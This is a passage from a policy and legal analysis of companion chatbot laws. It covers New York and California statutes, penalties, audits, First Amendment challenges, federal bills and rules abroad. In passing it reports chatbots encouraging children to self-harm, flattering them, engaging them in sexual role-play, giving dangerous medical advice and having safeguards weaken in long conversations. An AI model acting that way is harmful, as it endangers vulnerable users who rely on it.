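Fines under New York's first law go to a new suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. If a court imposed one penalty a day, a company that broke the law every day for a year would owe at most about $5.5 million, which a large operator could easily afford.

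The maximum penalty under New York's second law depends on how a court counts violations. The law forbids providing an unsafe feature to a user, so a judge might count each feature, each child or each reply. If one flattering character talked to 10,000 children, the maximum would be $25,000 if the judge counted features and $250 million if the judge counted children. California's law avoids most of this uncertainty by counting affected children. For the same 10,000 children, an operator could owe up to $50 million for negligence or $150 million for an intentional violation.

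New York's bill would originally have let injured people sue for actual and punitive damages, according to the January 2026 version published by the New York State Senate. If a user had harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Causation is the hardest thing for a family to prove, so this presumption could have decided many cases. Bot Mutiny's summary of the signed law and The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, describe enforcement only by the attorney general.

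The signed text of SB 1119, reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, keeps the maximum penalties that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July but limits private suits. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can sue over a missing crisis protocol, unsafe default settings or the listed chatbot behaviour, but they cannot use the law to sue an operator for failing to check ages, skipping an audit or selling a child's data.

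SB 1119 will leave families worse off for some violations. Under SB 243, a child injured because an operator broke the law's special rules for minors could claim at least $1,000 per violation without proving the size of the loss. SB 1119 replaces those rules with ones under which the child can claim only actual damages. The $1,000 minimum still applies to SB 243's remaining duties, including its crisis protocol for users of all ages. Families can also still sue for negligence and defective products, as the Raines are doing.

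Colorado's draft rules list features that mark a chatbot as a companion, which should also help investigators. The rules may lower the cost of compliance too. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy both Colorado and California.

### State suits under older laws

The best-known state cases do not depend on companion chatbot laws. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman accused Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Kentucky is not one of the twelve states with a companion chatbot law, so Coleman relied on consumer protection, data breach and privacy laws. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* noted that the privacy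 law had taken effect only eight days earlier.

Florida, which also isn't one of the twelve, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1 under its law against unfair and deceptive practices. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. The state also claims that users have lost critical thinking skills, which would be much harder to prove. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to model their cases on the suit and legislators to draw on it when deciding what to prohibit. Eight more attorneys general brought similar claims against OpenAI in October.

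A deception claim does not require proof that a chatbot caused a death. It also avoids most free-speech objections, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. But it depends on what the company promised, so an operator that openly sold a reckless product and never called it safe would be harder to sue this way. A companion chatbot law would be more useful against that operator.

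A first case under one of those laws could come only from New York, California or Hawaii before January 2027, when Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect. The parents of Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine probably could not use any of these laws, because their children died before the first one took effect.

### What the reports and audits will show

| Duty in California | Starts | What it will show | What it will leave out |
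|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report on crisis referrals (SB 243) | July 1, 2027 | Number of referrals; the operator's procedures | How many people were at risk, and what happened to them |
| Risk assessment (SB 1119) | July 1, 2027 | The operator's own tests for harm to children | Harm to actual users |
| Independent audit (SB 1119) | By January 1, 2029 for existing chatbots | Whether the operator followed the law, and how it tested its safeguards | Changes in children's health |
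| Incident reports (SB 1119) | July 2027 to operators; by January 2028 to the attorney general | Failures that somebody noticed | How common such failures are |
| Preserved conversations (SB 1119) | July 1, 2027 | What a chatbot wrote before a child's serious self-harm or death | What would have happened without the chatbot |

Operators will send their SB 243 reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data. The number of referrals will be easy to misread. The crisis detector in the earlier example flagged 11,335 of a million users, and 1,350 of those flagged were at risk. If the operator improved the detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of users who were not at risk instead of 1%, it would flag about 6,340 people, 44% fewer, but still find the same 1,350 at-risk users. Someone comparing the two annual reports might conclude that fewer users were suicidal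 or that the operator had become careless.

The reports also count referrals rather than people. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so one teenager could add 100 to an annual total. The figures would be more useful if operators also published how many users they had, how many different people received a referral, and how many opened the link. SB 1119's direct connection to a crisis line would make it easy to count how many people opened the link, but the law does not require operators to publish that number.

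Risk assessments will contain more detail, because the signed text published by CalMatters requires operators to summarise their evaluations of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. An operator that uses only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. That requirement is sensible because developers can train a model to do well on a public test without making it safer in other conversations.

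An operator must complete an assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, so a chatbot that stayed the same after July 2027 would not need one, though large operators update their models often. The public will not see the assessments, only a "high-level" child safety policy on the operator's website.

Auditors will see much more, including the operator's documents and its tests of its own safeguards. The operator chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing. But the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. To protect trade secrets or users' privacy, the operator may restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

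The attorney general normally receives only a summary, which the operator writes and an executive confirms, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs a reason to get the full report, and a misleading summary could hide that reason. SB 1119 also contains a second version of the audit section, which omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence and the perjury requirement. That version applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027.

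Legislators removed researchers' access to audit data, along with other provisions that would have let outsiders learn from failures. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July bill would have let people who reported an incident to an operator read other people's reports. A California Legislature analysis of the bill's costs also described an annual public report by the attorney general, covering compliance rates, common failures across the industry and the most effective safeguards. Without that report, each operator will publish its own short summary, and nobody is required to combine the results.

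The preserved conversations may be the most useful evidence for families. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years in an exportable form. It must do the same after alerting a parent to an imminent threat. Families would no longer have to rely on finding the conversations on an unlocked phone. But the operator has no such duty if it never learns of the death, so parents would still need to tell it.

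### The video game case

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have asked a court to strike down a companion chatbot law. This could change soon, since companies often sue shortly before a law takes effect, and New York's second law takes effect on January 1. Companies would probably argue that the law violates the First Amendment.

The outcome would depend heavily on which test the judge applied. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that restricts speech regardless of content may face intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, as the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains. If a law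 does not restrict protected speech, a judge usually asks only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for it.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological studies, but Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that these showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects, such as children feeling more aggressive or making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's expert had found effects of about the same size from television violence, including cartoons.

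Scalia wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He also thought the law covered too little, because it did not restrict other violent entertainment, and too much, because some parents did not mind the games. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought the Court should defer to a legislature that had weighed conflicting research, and he listed many studies in support of the law.

Legislators would have a similar problem defending some chatbot rules. The published trials found little average effect on mental health, and none included children. In CCIA's *FLOOR ALERT* against California's vetoed AB 1064, industry groups cited *Brown* and accused legislators of acting on "evidence-free moral concerns". That accusation was too strong, since experiments had already shown that flattering chatbots could change people's judgement, and testers posing as teenagers had easily got chatbots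 to engage in sexual role-play. But nobody had shown that chatbots raise the suicide rate, and judging by *Brown*, a court may ask for that kind of proof.

Two differences from *Brown* could help the states. Unlike a video game, which offers every player the same violent scenes, a chatbot responds to an individual child and can keep encouraging that child after they disclose suicidal thoughts. Justice Samuel Alito agreed in *Brown* that the law was invalid, though on grounds of vagueness, and warned against assuming that new technology is the same as older media. States can also restrict sexual material for minors without the evidence that *Brown* demanded, because the Supreme Court allowed this in *Ginsberg v. New York* in 1968.

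Even a ban on encouraging suicide may not survive a court challenge. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled in the case of a former nurse who had urged suicidal people online to kill themselves. It struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to encourage or advise suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it. Rules for chatbots are easier to defend if, like SB 1119, they protect only children, punish companies with fines instead of prison, and require reasonable precautions.

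### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

States could avoid strict scrutiny if a chatbot's replies were not protected speech. The argument is that the First Amendment protects people who have something to express, and a language model only calculates likely words. Nobody at Character.AI chose the message that a particular boy received, and the company may not have known about it. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a platform's decisions might have less protection if AI made them without a person deciding what to express.

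Judge Anne Conway considered this question in Megan Garcia's case in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called her decision the first ruling in the Character.AI suits. Conway was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, because Character.AI had not explained why a language model's words should count as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and other judges do not have to follow it.

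The stronger reply relies on users' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The foreign governments that published it had no First Amendment rights to assert, but the Americans who wanted to read it did. A person who asks a chatbot about religion or abortion has much the same interest in getting an answer, even if no human wrote it.

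If a chatbot's output had no free-speech protection, a state could forbid chatbots from criticising its governor. Few judges would accept that, so courts will probably protect at least some output. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) reaches the same conclusion about current law but thinks it leaves the public with too little protection. Mei mainly analyses sexual images and political misinformation, so the argument applies to companion chatbots only by analogy.

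Companies can also argue that a chatbot's replies express the company's own choices, because the company trains the model and writes the rules it follows. In a challenge to a different Colorado law, on discrimination by AI, xAI argued that developing a model is itself expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. This argument is risky for a company that is also defending a wrongful-death suit, because the more control it claims over the replies, the harder it becomes to deny responsibility for a harmful one.

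A court could also protect a chatbot's words and still let a state regulate the features around them. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block SB 976, the state's law on addictive social media feeds. The judge described a personalised feed for minors as a "mirror" of their own interests, not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). This reasoning might support limits on push notifications or persistent memory. It fits a ban on flattery less well, because a feed mostly arranges other people's posts, while a chatbot writes its own replies.

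### Age checks, time limits and warnings

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is the best precedent for states that want age checks. Texas required websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and Texas did not have to produce studies proving that pornography harms children.

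The decision should help a state defend a requirement for age checks before sexual role-play. It helps much less with an assistant that people mostly use for recipes and homework, because adults would have to pass an age check to reach speech that is lawful even for children. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' use of online platforms when obscenity was not at issue.

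In 2026, courts reached different conclusions about social media laws. Most of the rulings were preliminary, meaning a judge assessed which side would probably win and decided whether the state could enforce the law in the meantime.

- In late February, a federal judge blocked Virginia's law, according to Bissell, in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*. It limited under-16s to one hour a day on each service unless a parent changed the limit.
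- In March, a federal appeals court overturned large parts of an order blocking California's rules on how websites use children's data, as Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reported.
- In June, another appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology blog Techdirt, criticised the judges for relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the picture was more complicated.
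- The same month, a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but allowed a dashboard through which parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

The Virginia case is the most worrying for SB 1119, which also sets daily limits that a parent can change. California could reply that social media carries messages between people, while its law limits conversations with a machine. But teenagers also use assistants to learn about politics or health, and legislators had no research supporting the specific limits they chose.

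Notices are easier to defend. If a law makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product, a court may ask only whether the rule is reasonably related to a sufficient government interest and not too burdensome. A statement that a chatbot is AI should qualify. Health warnings are riskier, and in November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about the health effects of their platforms (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). SB 243, as enacted by the California Legislature, requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which an operator could challenge as a disputed opinion.

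Three weeks after signing the second chatbot law, New York Governor Kathy Hochul acted on such concerns. On November 20, 2026, she vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI companies warn users of possible errors. Legislators had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several of them. Hochul objected that the bill would also apply to artistic content that nobody expects to be factual, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). The chatbot law she signed has a similar weakness, since it restricts fictional characters as well as deceptive ones.

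### Which rules are most at risk

No court has yet decided which test applies to each part of these laws, so the middle column below is a prediction.

| Rule | Likely test | Evidence the state could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Lenient test for factual disclosures | The notice is true and costs little |
| Age check before sexual role-play | Intermediate scrutiny | Little needed after *Paxton* |
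| Age check for every chatbot | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | Some for companionship, almost none for ordinary tasks |
| Default time limits | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | Long conversations in lawsuits, but no study of the limits |
| Ban on encouraging a child to self-harm | Strict scrutiny | Chat logs and tests, but no measured effect on suicide |
| Ban on flattering a child | Strict scrutiny | Experiments on adults' judgement |
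| Ban on giving a child personal opinions | Strict scrutiny | Almost none |

New York's ban on opinions is the easiest rule to challenge. It restricts chatbots based on what they write, applies even if the child asks for an opinion, and blocks many harmless answers. A company could also argue that the undefined word "sycophancy" is too vague, using Alito's reasoning in *Brown* that a law must give businesses fair notice of what it forbids. SB 1119 is harder to challenge because it requires only reasonable measures and lets parents change most of the restrictive settings. If a court struck down one of its rules, a severability clause would keep the rest in force.

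Judges don't always rule on the free-speech question when deciding whether to block a law. xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, as Levy and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press. In September a judge refused to block the ban, finding that the balance of harms weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. A state could make a similar argument for rules against sexual role-play between chatbots and children, but it would be less convincing for a ban on compliments from chatbots.

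A challenge to another law could also weaken the chatbot laws. In November, NetChoice sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which regulates social media feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The January version of the chatbot bill borrowed its permitted age-check methods from that act. California's SB 1119 similarly relies on SB 976's standard for users who open a chatbot in a browser. If a court rejected either state's age checks for social media, operators could use the ruling to argue against the same checks for chatbots.

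## National laws and proposals

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on companion chatbots. The House approved modest rules in June, and Senate committees approved three stricter bills, but all four will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. The White House has been trying to override state AI laws. Abroad, China and Australia have binding rules for companion chatbots, and Italy fined the company behind Replika under ordinary privacy law.

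### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, six weeks after Hawley's hearing on chatbot harms. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* cited the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as motivation for the bill.

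The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would forbid operators to let minors use any "AI companion", however safe. This goes further than California's vetoed AB 1064, which would have allowed companions that could not foreseeably cause certain harms. Under the GUARD Act, every companion user would have to create an account and prove they are an adult. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, operators would have to freeze each existing companion account until its owner passed an age check.

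Operators would also have to repeat the age checks periodically. The committee's text does not require users to prove their age every time they talk to a companion, although The Record reported that it would. Operators could not rely only on a birth date typed in by the user. Age information from a phone's operating system would count if it came from a verified identity document. California's age signal might therefore not be enough, because it depends on what someone enters when setting up the device.

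The bill's reach depends on its definition of a companion. A chatbot qualifies if it simulates a sustained relationship or "emotional interaction" and does any one of the following:

- shows persistent affection or attachment to the user
- engages in interactions that involve emotional disclosures from the user
- keeps a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

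The bill's definition would clearly cover Character.AI. It might cover ChatGPT when a teenager mentions a breakup and it answers sympathetically, but not when the same teenager asks about algebra. An operator can't easily check ages for only part of a conversation, so it might exclude minors altogether or have its assistant refuse to discuss feelings. The digital rights group EFF warned that the definition could cover even a customer service bot that tries to empathise, although the bill exempts bots that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose.

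The criminal provisions cover all chatbots, not only companion chatbots. A company would commit an offence if it offered a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or solicited, induced or coerced them to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term. One unexpected reply would probably not make a company guilty, but the risk of conviction would be much higher if the company received credible reports of such replies and kept the chatbot running unchanged.

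The GUARD Act would also require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. But the bill contains no crisis protocol. A suicidal 16-year-old could still use an assistant that fell outside the bill's definition, and the bill would not require it to give her a hotline number.

The bill's findings describe protecting children from AI companions as "a compelling governmental interest", a phrase from the strict scrutiny test. The findings cite no study or case to support this, and Congress can't make the interest compelling by declaring it so. A court would also ask whether a complete ban was narrowly tailored, and opponents could point to the less restrictive laws in California and Washington.

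### The chatbot rules in the KIDS Act

On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267–117 for the KIDS Act, a package that mostly concerns social media, games and privacy. Its chatbot rules, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *KIDS Act* (2026), protect users under 17 whom an operator knows, or should have known, to be minors. This text dates from a week before the vote. It requires an operator to:

- disclose that the chatbot is AI at the first interaction and whenever the user asks
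- give details of a crisis hotline when the user raises suicide
- have reasonable policies to ensure that the chatbot advises a break after three hours of uninterrupted use
- have reasonable policies to address sexual exploitation, illegal gambling, and the promotion of drugs, tobacco and alcohol
- keep the chatbot from claiming to be a licensed professional

These rules would add little in California, but they would be the first of their kind in most of the 38 states without a companion chatbot law. They would have done little for the teenagers in the lawsuits. Amaurie Lacey, at 17, was too old to be covered, and OpenAI says ChatGPT had already referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. The bill also defines sexual exploitation and abuse using federal crimes such as trafficking and child pornography, which may leave out much of the written role-play the families describe.

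The best proposal in the package is a four-year study by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It would follow minors to evaluate the risks and benefits of chatbots for loneliness, social skills, anxiety, depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The study could fill the largest gap in the evidence, because none of the major trials included children.

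The schedule is a problem because the NIH would have only four years from enactment to recruit thousands of families, run the study, analyse the results and report them. To separate cause from effect, the researchers would also need to know how lonely or depressed the children were before they began using chatbots.

Suicides would be too rare to study. At the 2021 rate, about four teenagers in a sample of 10,000 would die by suicide in four years. The study could instead measure suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which are much more common.

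### The Senate Commerce Committee's bills

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved two more chatbot bills by voice vote, along with a bill to study AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

The CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies mainly on parents. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the account would start with the most protective settings. Families could link their accounts. As introduced, the bill would have let parents limit the child's time on the chatbot and the chatbot's memory, and receive a full record of the child's conversations, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. The original text from the U.S. Congress would also have required operators to close the existing accounts of teenagers without parental consent.

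Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to a single federal rule about how teenagers get access to AI. Parents' access to full conversations is the most troubling part of the original bill. It would help a parent who suspected sexual role-play, but a teenager afraid of that parent would lose a private place to ask for help.

The amended bill would also require operators to notify a parent if a child asked about committing suicide. Senator John Curtis's office describes this duty without conditions, while Cruz said it applied when the child had a linked family account. California's SB 1119 limits alerts to imminent threats, but neither summary mentions such a limit. Even a good detector mostly flags users who are not at risk, so a broad duty could produce many false alarms.

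Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act deals with memory, advertising and features that encourage heavy use. The version he proposed in committee (U.S. Senate, *Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026) would ban notifications, rewards for frequent use, unprompted messages, and the typing bubbles that make a chatbot look like a person writing a text. It would also ban advertising to minors and training models on their data.

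Under the same version, a chatbot could use personal information only from the current session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first. Oddly, this would let the chatbot use information for longer when a minor wrote more often. A girl who writes for an hour every evening would start a new session each day, because almost 23 hours pass between her conversations. A boy who writes at breakfast, after school and at bedtime never leaves a 12-hour gap, so his session would last the full three days and the chatbot could use what he wrote throughout.

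Parents could have extended these periods to a total of up to 30 days. According to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026), Cruz argued in committee that parents should be able to allow more because memory helps with activities such as learning a language. Senator Maria Cantwell answered that unlimited memory would put children at risk. The committee adopted amendments from Cruz and two other Republicans. It also removed families' right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

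Markey's findings show how the American cases entered federal bills. He states as fact that "in a couple tragic cases" a teenager died after a chatbot gave encouragement or advice, though no court has decided what caused those deaths. His finding that long conversations weaken safeguards is better supported because OpenAI has acknowledged this weakness in its own product.

Markey's version would also add questions about chatbot use to national health surveys and authorise $50 million a year from 2027 to 2030 for an existing research programme on technology and children's health, which would expand to cover chatbots. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House's section on the NIH study specifies no amount of funding.

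### How the four bills compare

| Bill | Users covered | Main duties | Enforcement | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Everyone for notices; under-18s for the ban | Age checks; no companions for minors | US attorney general; states can seek court orders | Keeps laws at least as protective |
| KIDS Act, chatbot rules | Known or probable under-17s | Notices, hotline details, break advice, safety policies | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and states | Overrides conflicting laws; keeps stronger ones |
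| CHATBOT Act | Children and teenagers | Parental consent, family accounts, crisis alerts | FTC and states | As introduced, overrides conflicting laws |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Known or probable under-18s | Limits on memory and engagement features; no advertising | FTC and states | Keeps laws at least as protective |

The entry on state law for the CHATBOT Act is based on CongressDocket's summary of the original bill. The other entries are based on the texts of the bills described above.

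None of the four proposals would let families sue under the new federal rules, but the KIDS Act would expressly preserve state product liability and injury law, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The Raines and other families could therefore continue their cases.

The House and Senate disagree about social media as well as chatbots. Senators want social media companies to have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm to minors, but the House removed it from its package. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) described this dispute on the day of the House vote. The package also contains the House's chatbot rules, so they could fail because of the dispute.

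In November, senators still hoped to attach child safety measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that the measure already in the Senate's proposed amendment concerned lawsuits over child sexual exploitation. The article mentioned none of the four chatbot bills. If the bills do not pass before January 3, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

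### The fight over state laws

The chatbot bills would mostly leave strong state laws in place. Proposals on AI in general are a larger threat to those laws. Technology companies have long asked for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, so that they can follow one set of rules. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warned of a patchwork that would complicate compliance without protecting children well. For example, an operator must show a minor an AI notice every hour in Washington and every three hours in Oregon, though it could satisfy both laws by using the shorter interval everywhere.

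In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

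An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs Congress or a court to do that, so the order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill. The bill was not to override state laws on child safety, among other subjects. This exception applies only to the proposed bill, and the order does not expressly forbid the task force from suing over a child safety law.

In June 2026, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Free-speech groups objected. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington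 block unsafe models*).

If a final bill exempted child safety, most of California's SB 1119 and New York's second law would probably survive. Protections for adults would be more at risk. New York's first law and part of California's SB 243 require crisis protocols and AI notices for users of every age, so a company could argue that these rules concern AI generally.

The case for one national standard is stronger for rules such as the wording of notices, where differences between states benefit nobody, than for some other rules. But Congress would be choosing a standard before anyone knows which states' rules work, and preempting state laws would end the comparisons between states that could show which ones do.

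### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 11, 2025, the FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders came 16 days after the Raines sued and four weeks after Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules.

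The FTC asked the companies how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits and use what people tell their chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It did not question the makers of Replika and Nomi, so the study may provide less information about businesses that sell only companionship.

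The companies' answers to the FTC could be better evidence than almost anything legislators have had, because only the companies know how many minors use their chatbots for hours at night, how often their filters miss sexual content, and what they found when they tested for harm. The FTC can use what it learns in later enforcement, but the orders impose no safety rules.

The FTC appears not to have published any findings from the orders by early December 2026. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At the same pace, its chatbot report would appear in mid-2029, two years after most of the state laws take effect.

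### China

China has written the most detailed national rules for companion chatbots. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on "human-like interactive" AI in December 2025. It and other agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users.

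The final measures forbid operators from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. This ban resembles the one in the GUARD Act, but targets particular kinds of relationships and still allows some other human-like services for minors.

The December draft shows what the regulator was worried about. It would have required operators to:

- assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene if these became extreme
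- remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use
- have a human take over when a user expressly said they intended suicide or self-harm, and contact a guardian or emergency contact
- avoid imitating the relatives of elderly users
- submit to a safety assessment on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones

American legislators have paid little attention to older people, though Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after trying to meet a Meta chatbot, was 76. The requirement that a human take over also goes further than any of the American laws, and it would be expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

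The draft cited China's civil code and its laws on data, cybersecurity and the protection of minors as its legal basis. It did not cite the American lawsuits. Concern about addiction fits existing Chinese policy, which already limits how long children may play online games. The measures also serve political control. They repeat the usual bans on content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so Chinese operators must monitor private conversations for such content as well as for signs of suicide.

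### Australia

Australia added companion chatbots to rules that began with pornography and other material unsuitable for children. In 2024 its online safety regulator, eSafety, told industry groups to draft codes on such material under the Online Safety Act. It registered the codes that cover companion chatbots in September 2025, and they took effect on March 9, 2026.

Under Australia's codes, operators of companion chatbots must keep children from receiving sexual content or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. If a chatbot can produce such material, its operator may have to check users' ages. A court can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes focus more on content than on relationships, so they give children little protection against a chatbot that flatters them or pleads with them to stay.

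The head of eSafety, Julie Inman Grant, said schools had reported 10- and 11-year-olds spending up to five or six hours a day with AI companions. Like lawsuits, such reports are a poor measure of how common a problem is, but they come from a different source and describe heavy use by children younger than any of the Americans who died. In October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI and three smaller companion companies, including the maker of Nomi, requiring them to explain how they protected children.

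### Italy, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Italy acted before any of the American cases arose. In February 2023, a year before Sewell Setzer died, its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited news reports and tests in which the chatbot gave children sexual or otherwise unsuitable replies. Replika asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but did not check their age.

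In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million for using personal data without a valid legal basis, having an inadequate privacy policy and lacking effective age checks. It also opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model. The authority could act without a chatbot law because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applied. But privacy law gives a regulator little control over what a chatbot tells a suicidal adult who has agreed to the use of their data.

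Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The European Commission proposed that duty in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. The ban could cover a companion chatbot that pressures a lonely child to spend money, but the need to show significant harm makes it hard to enforce. The Act has no specific crisis protocol for companion chatbots.

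In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. In November 2025, the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

In the United Kingdom, an American case directly influenced Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023. In November 2024, a few weeks after Megan Garcia sued, Ofcom wrote an open letter to online services. It cited the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and chatbots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom explained that the Act already covered services such as Character.AI, on which users share the chatbots they make, and the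 letter created no new duties.

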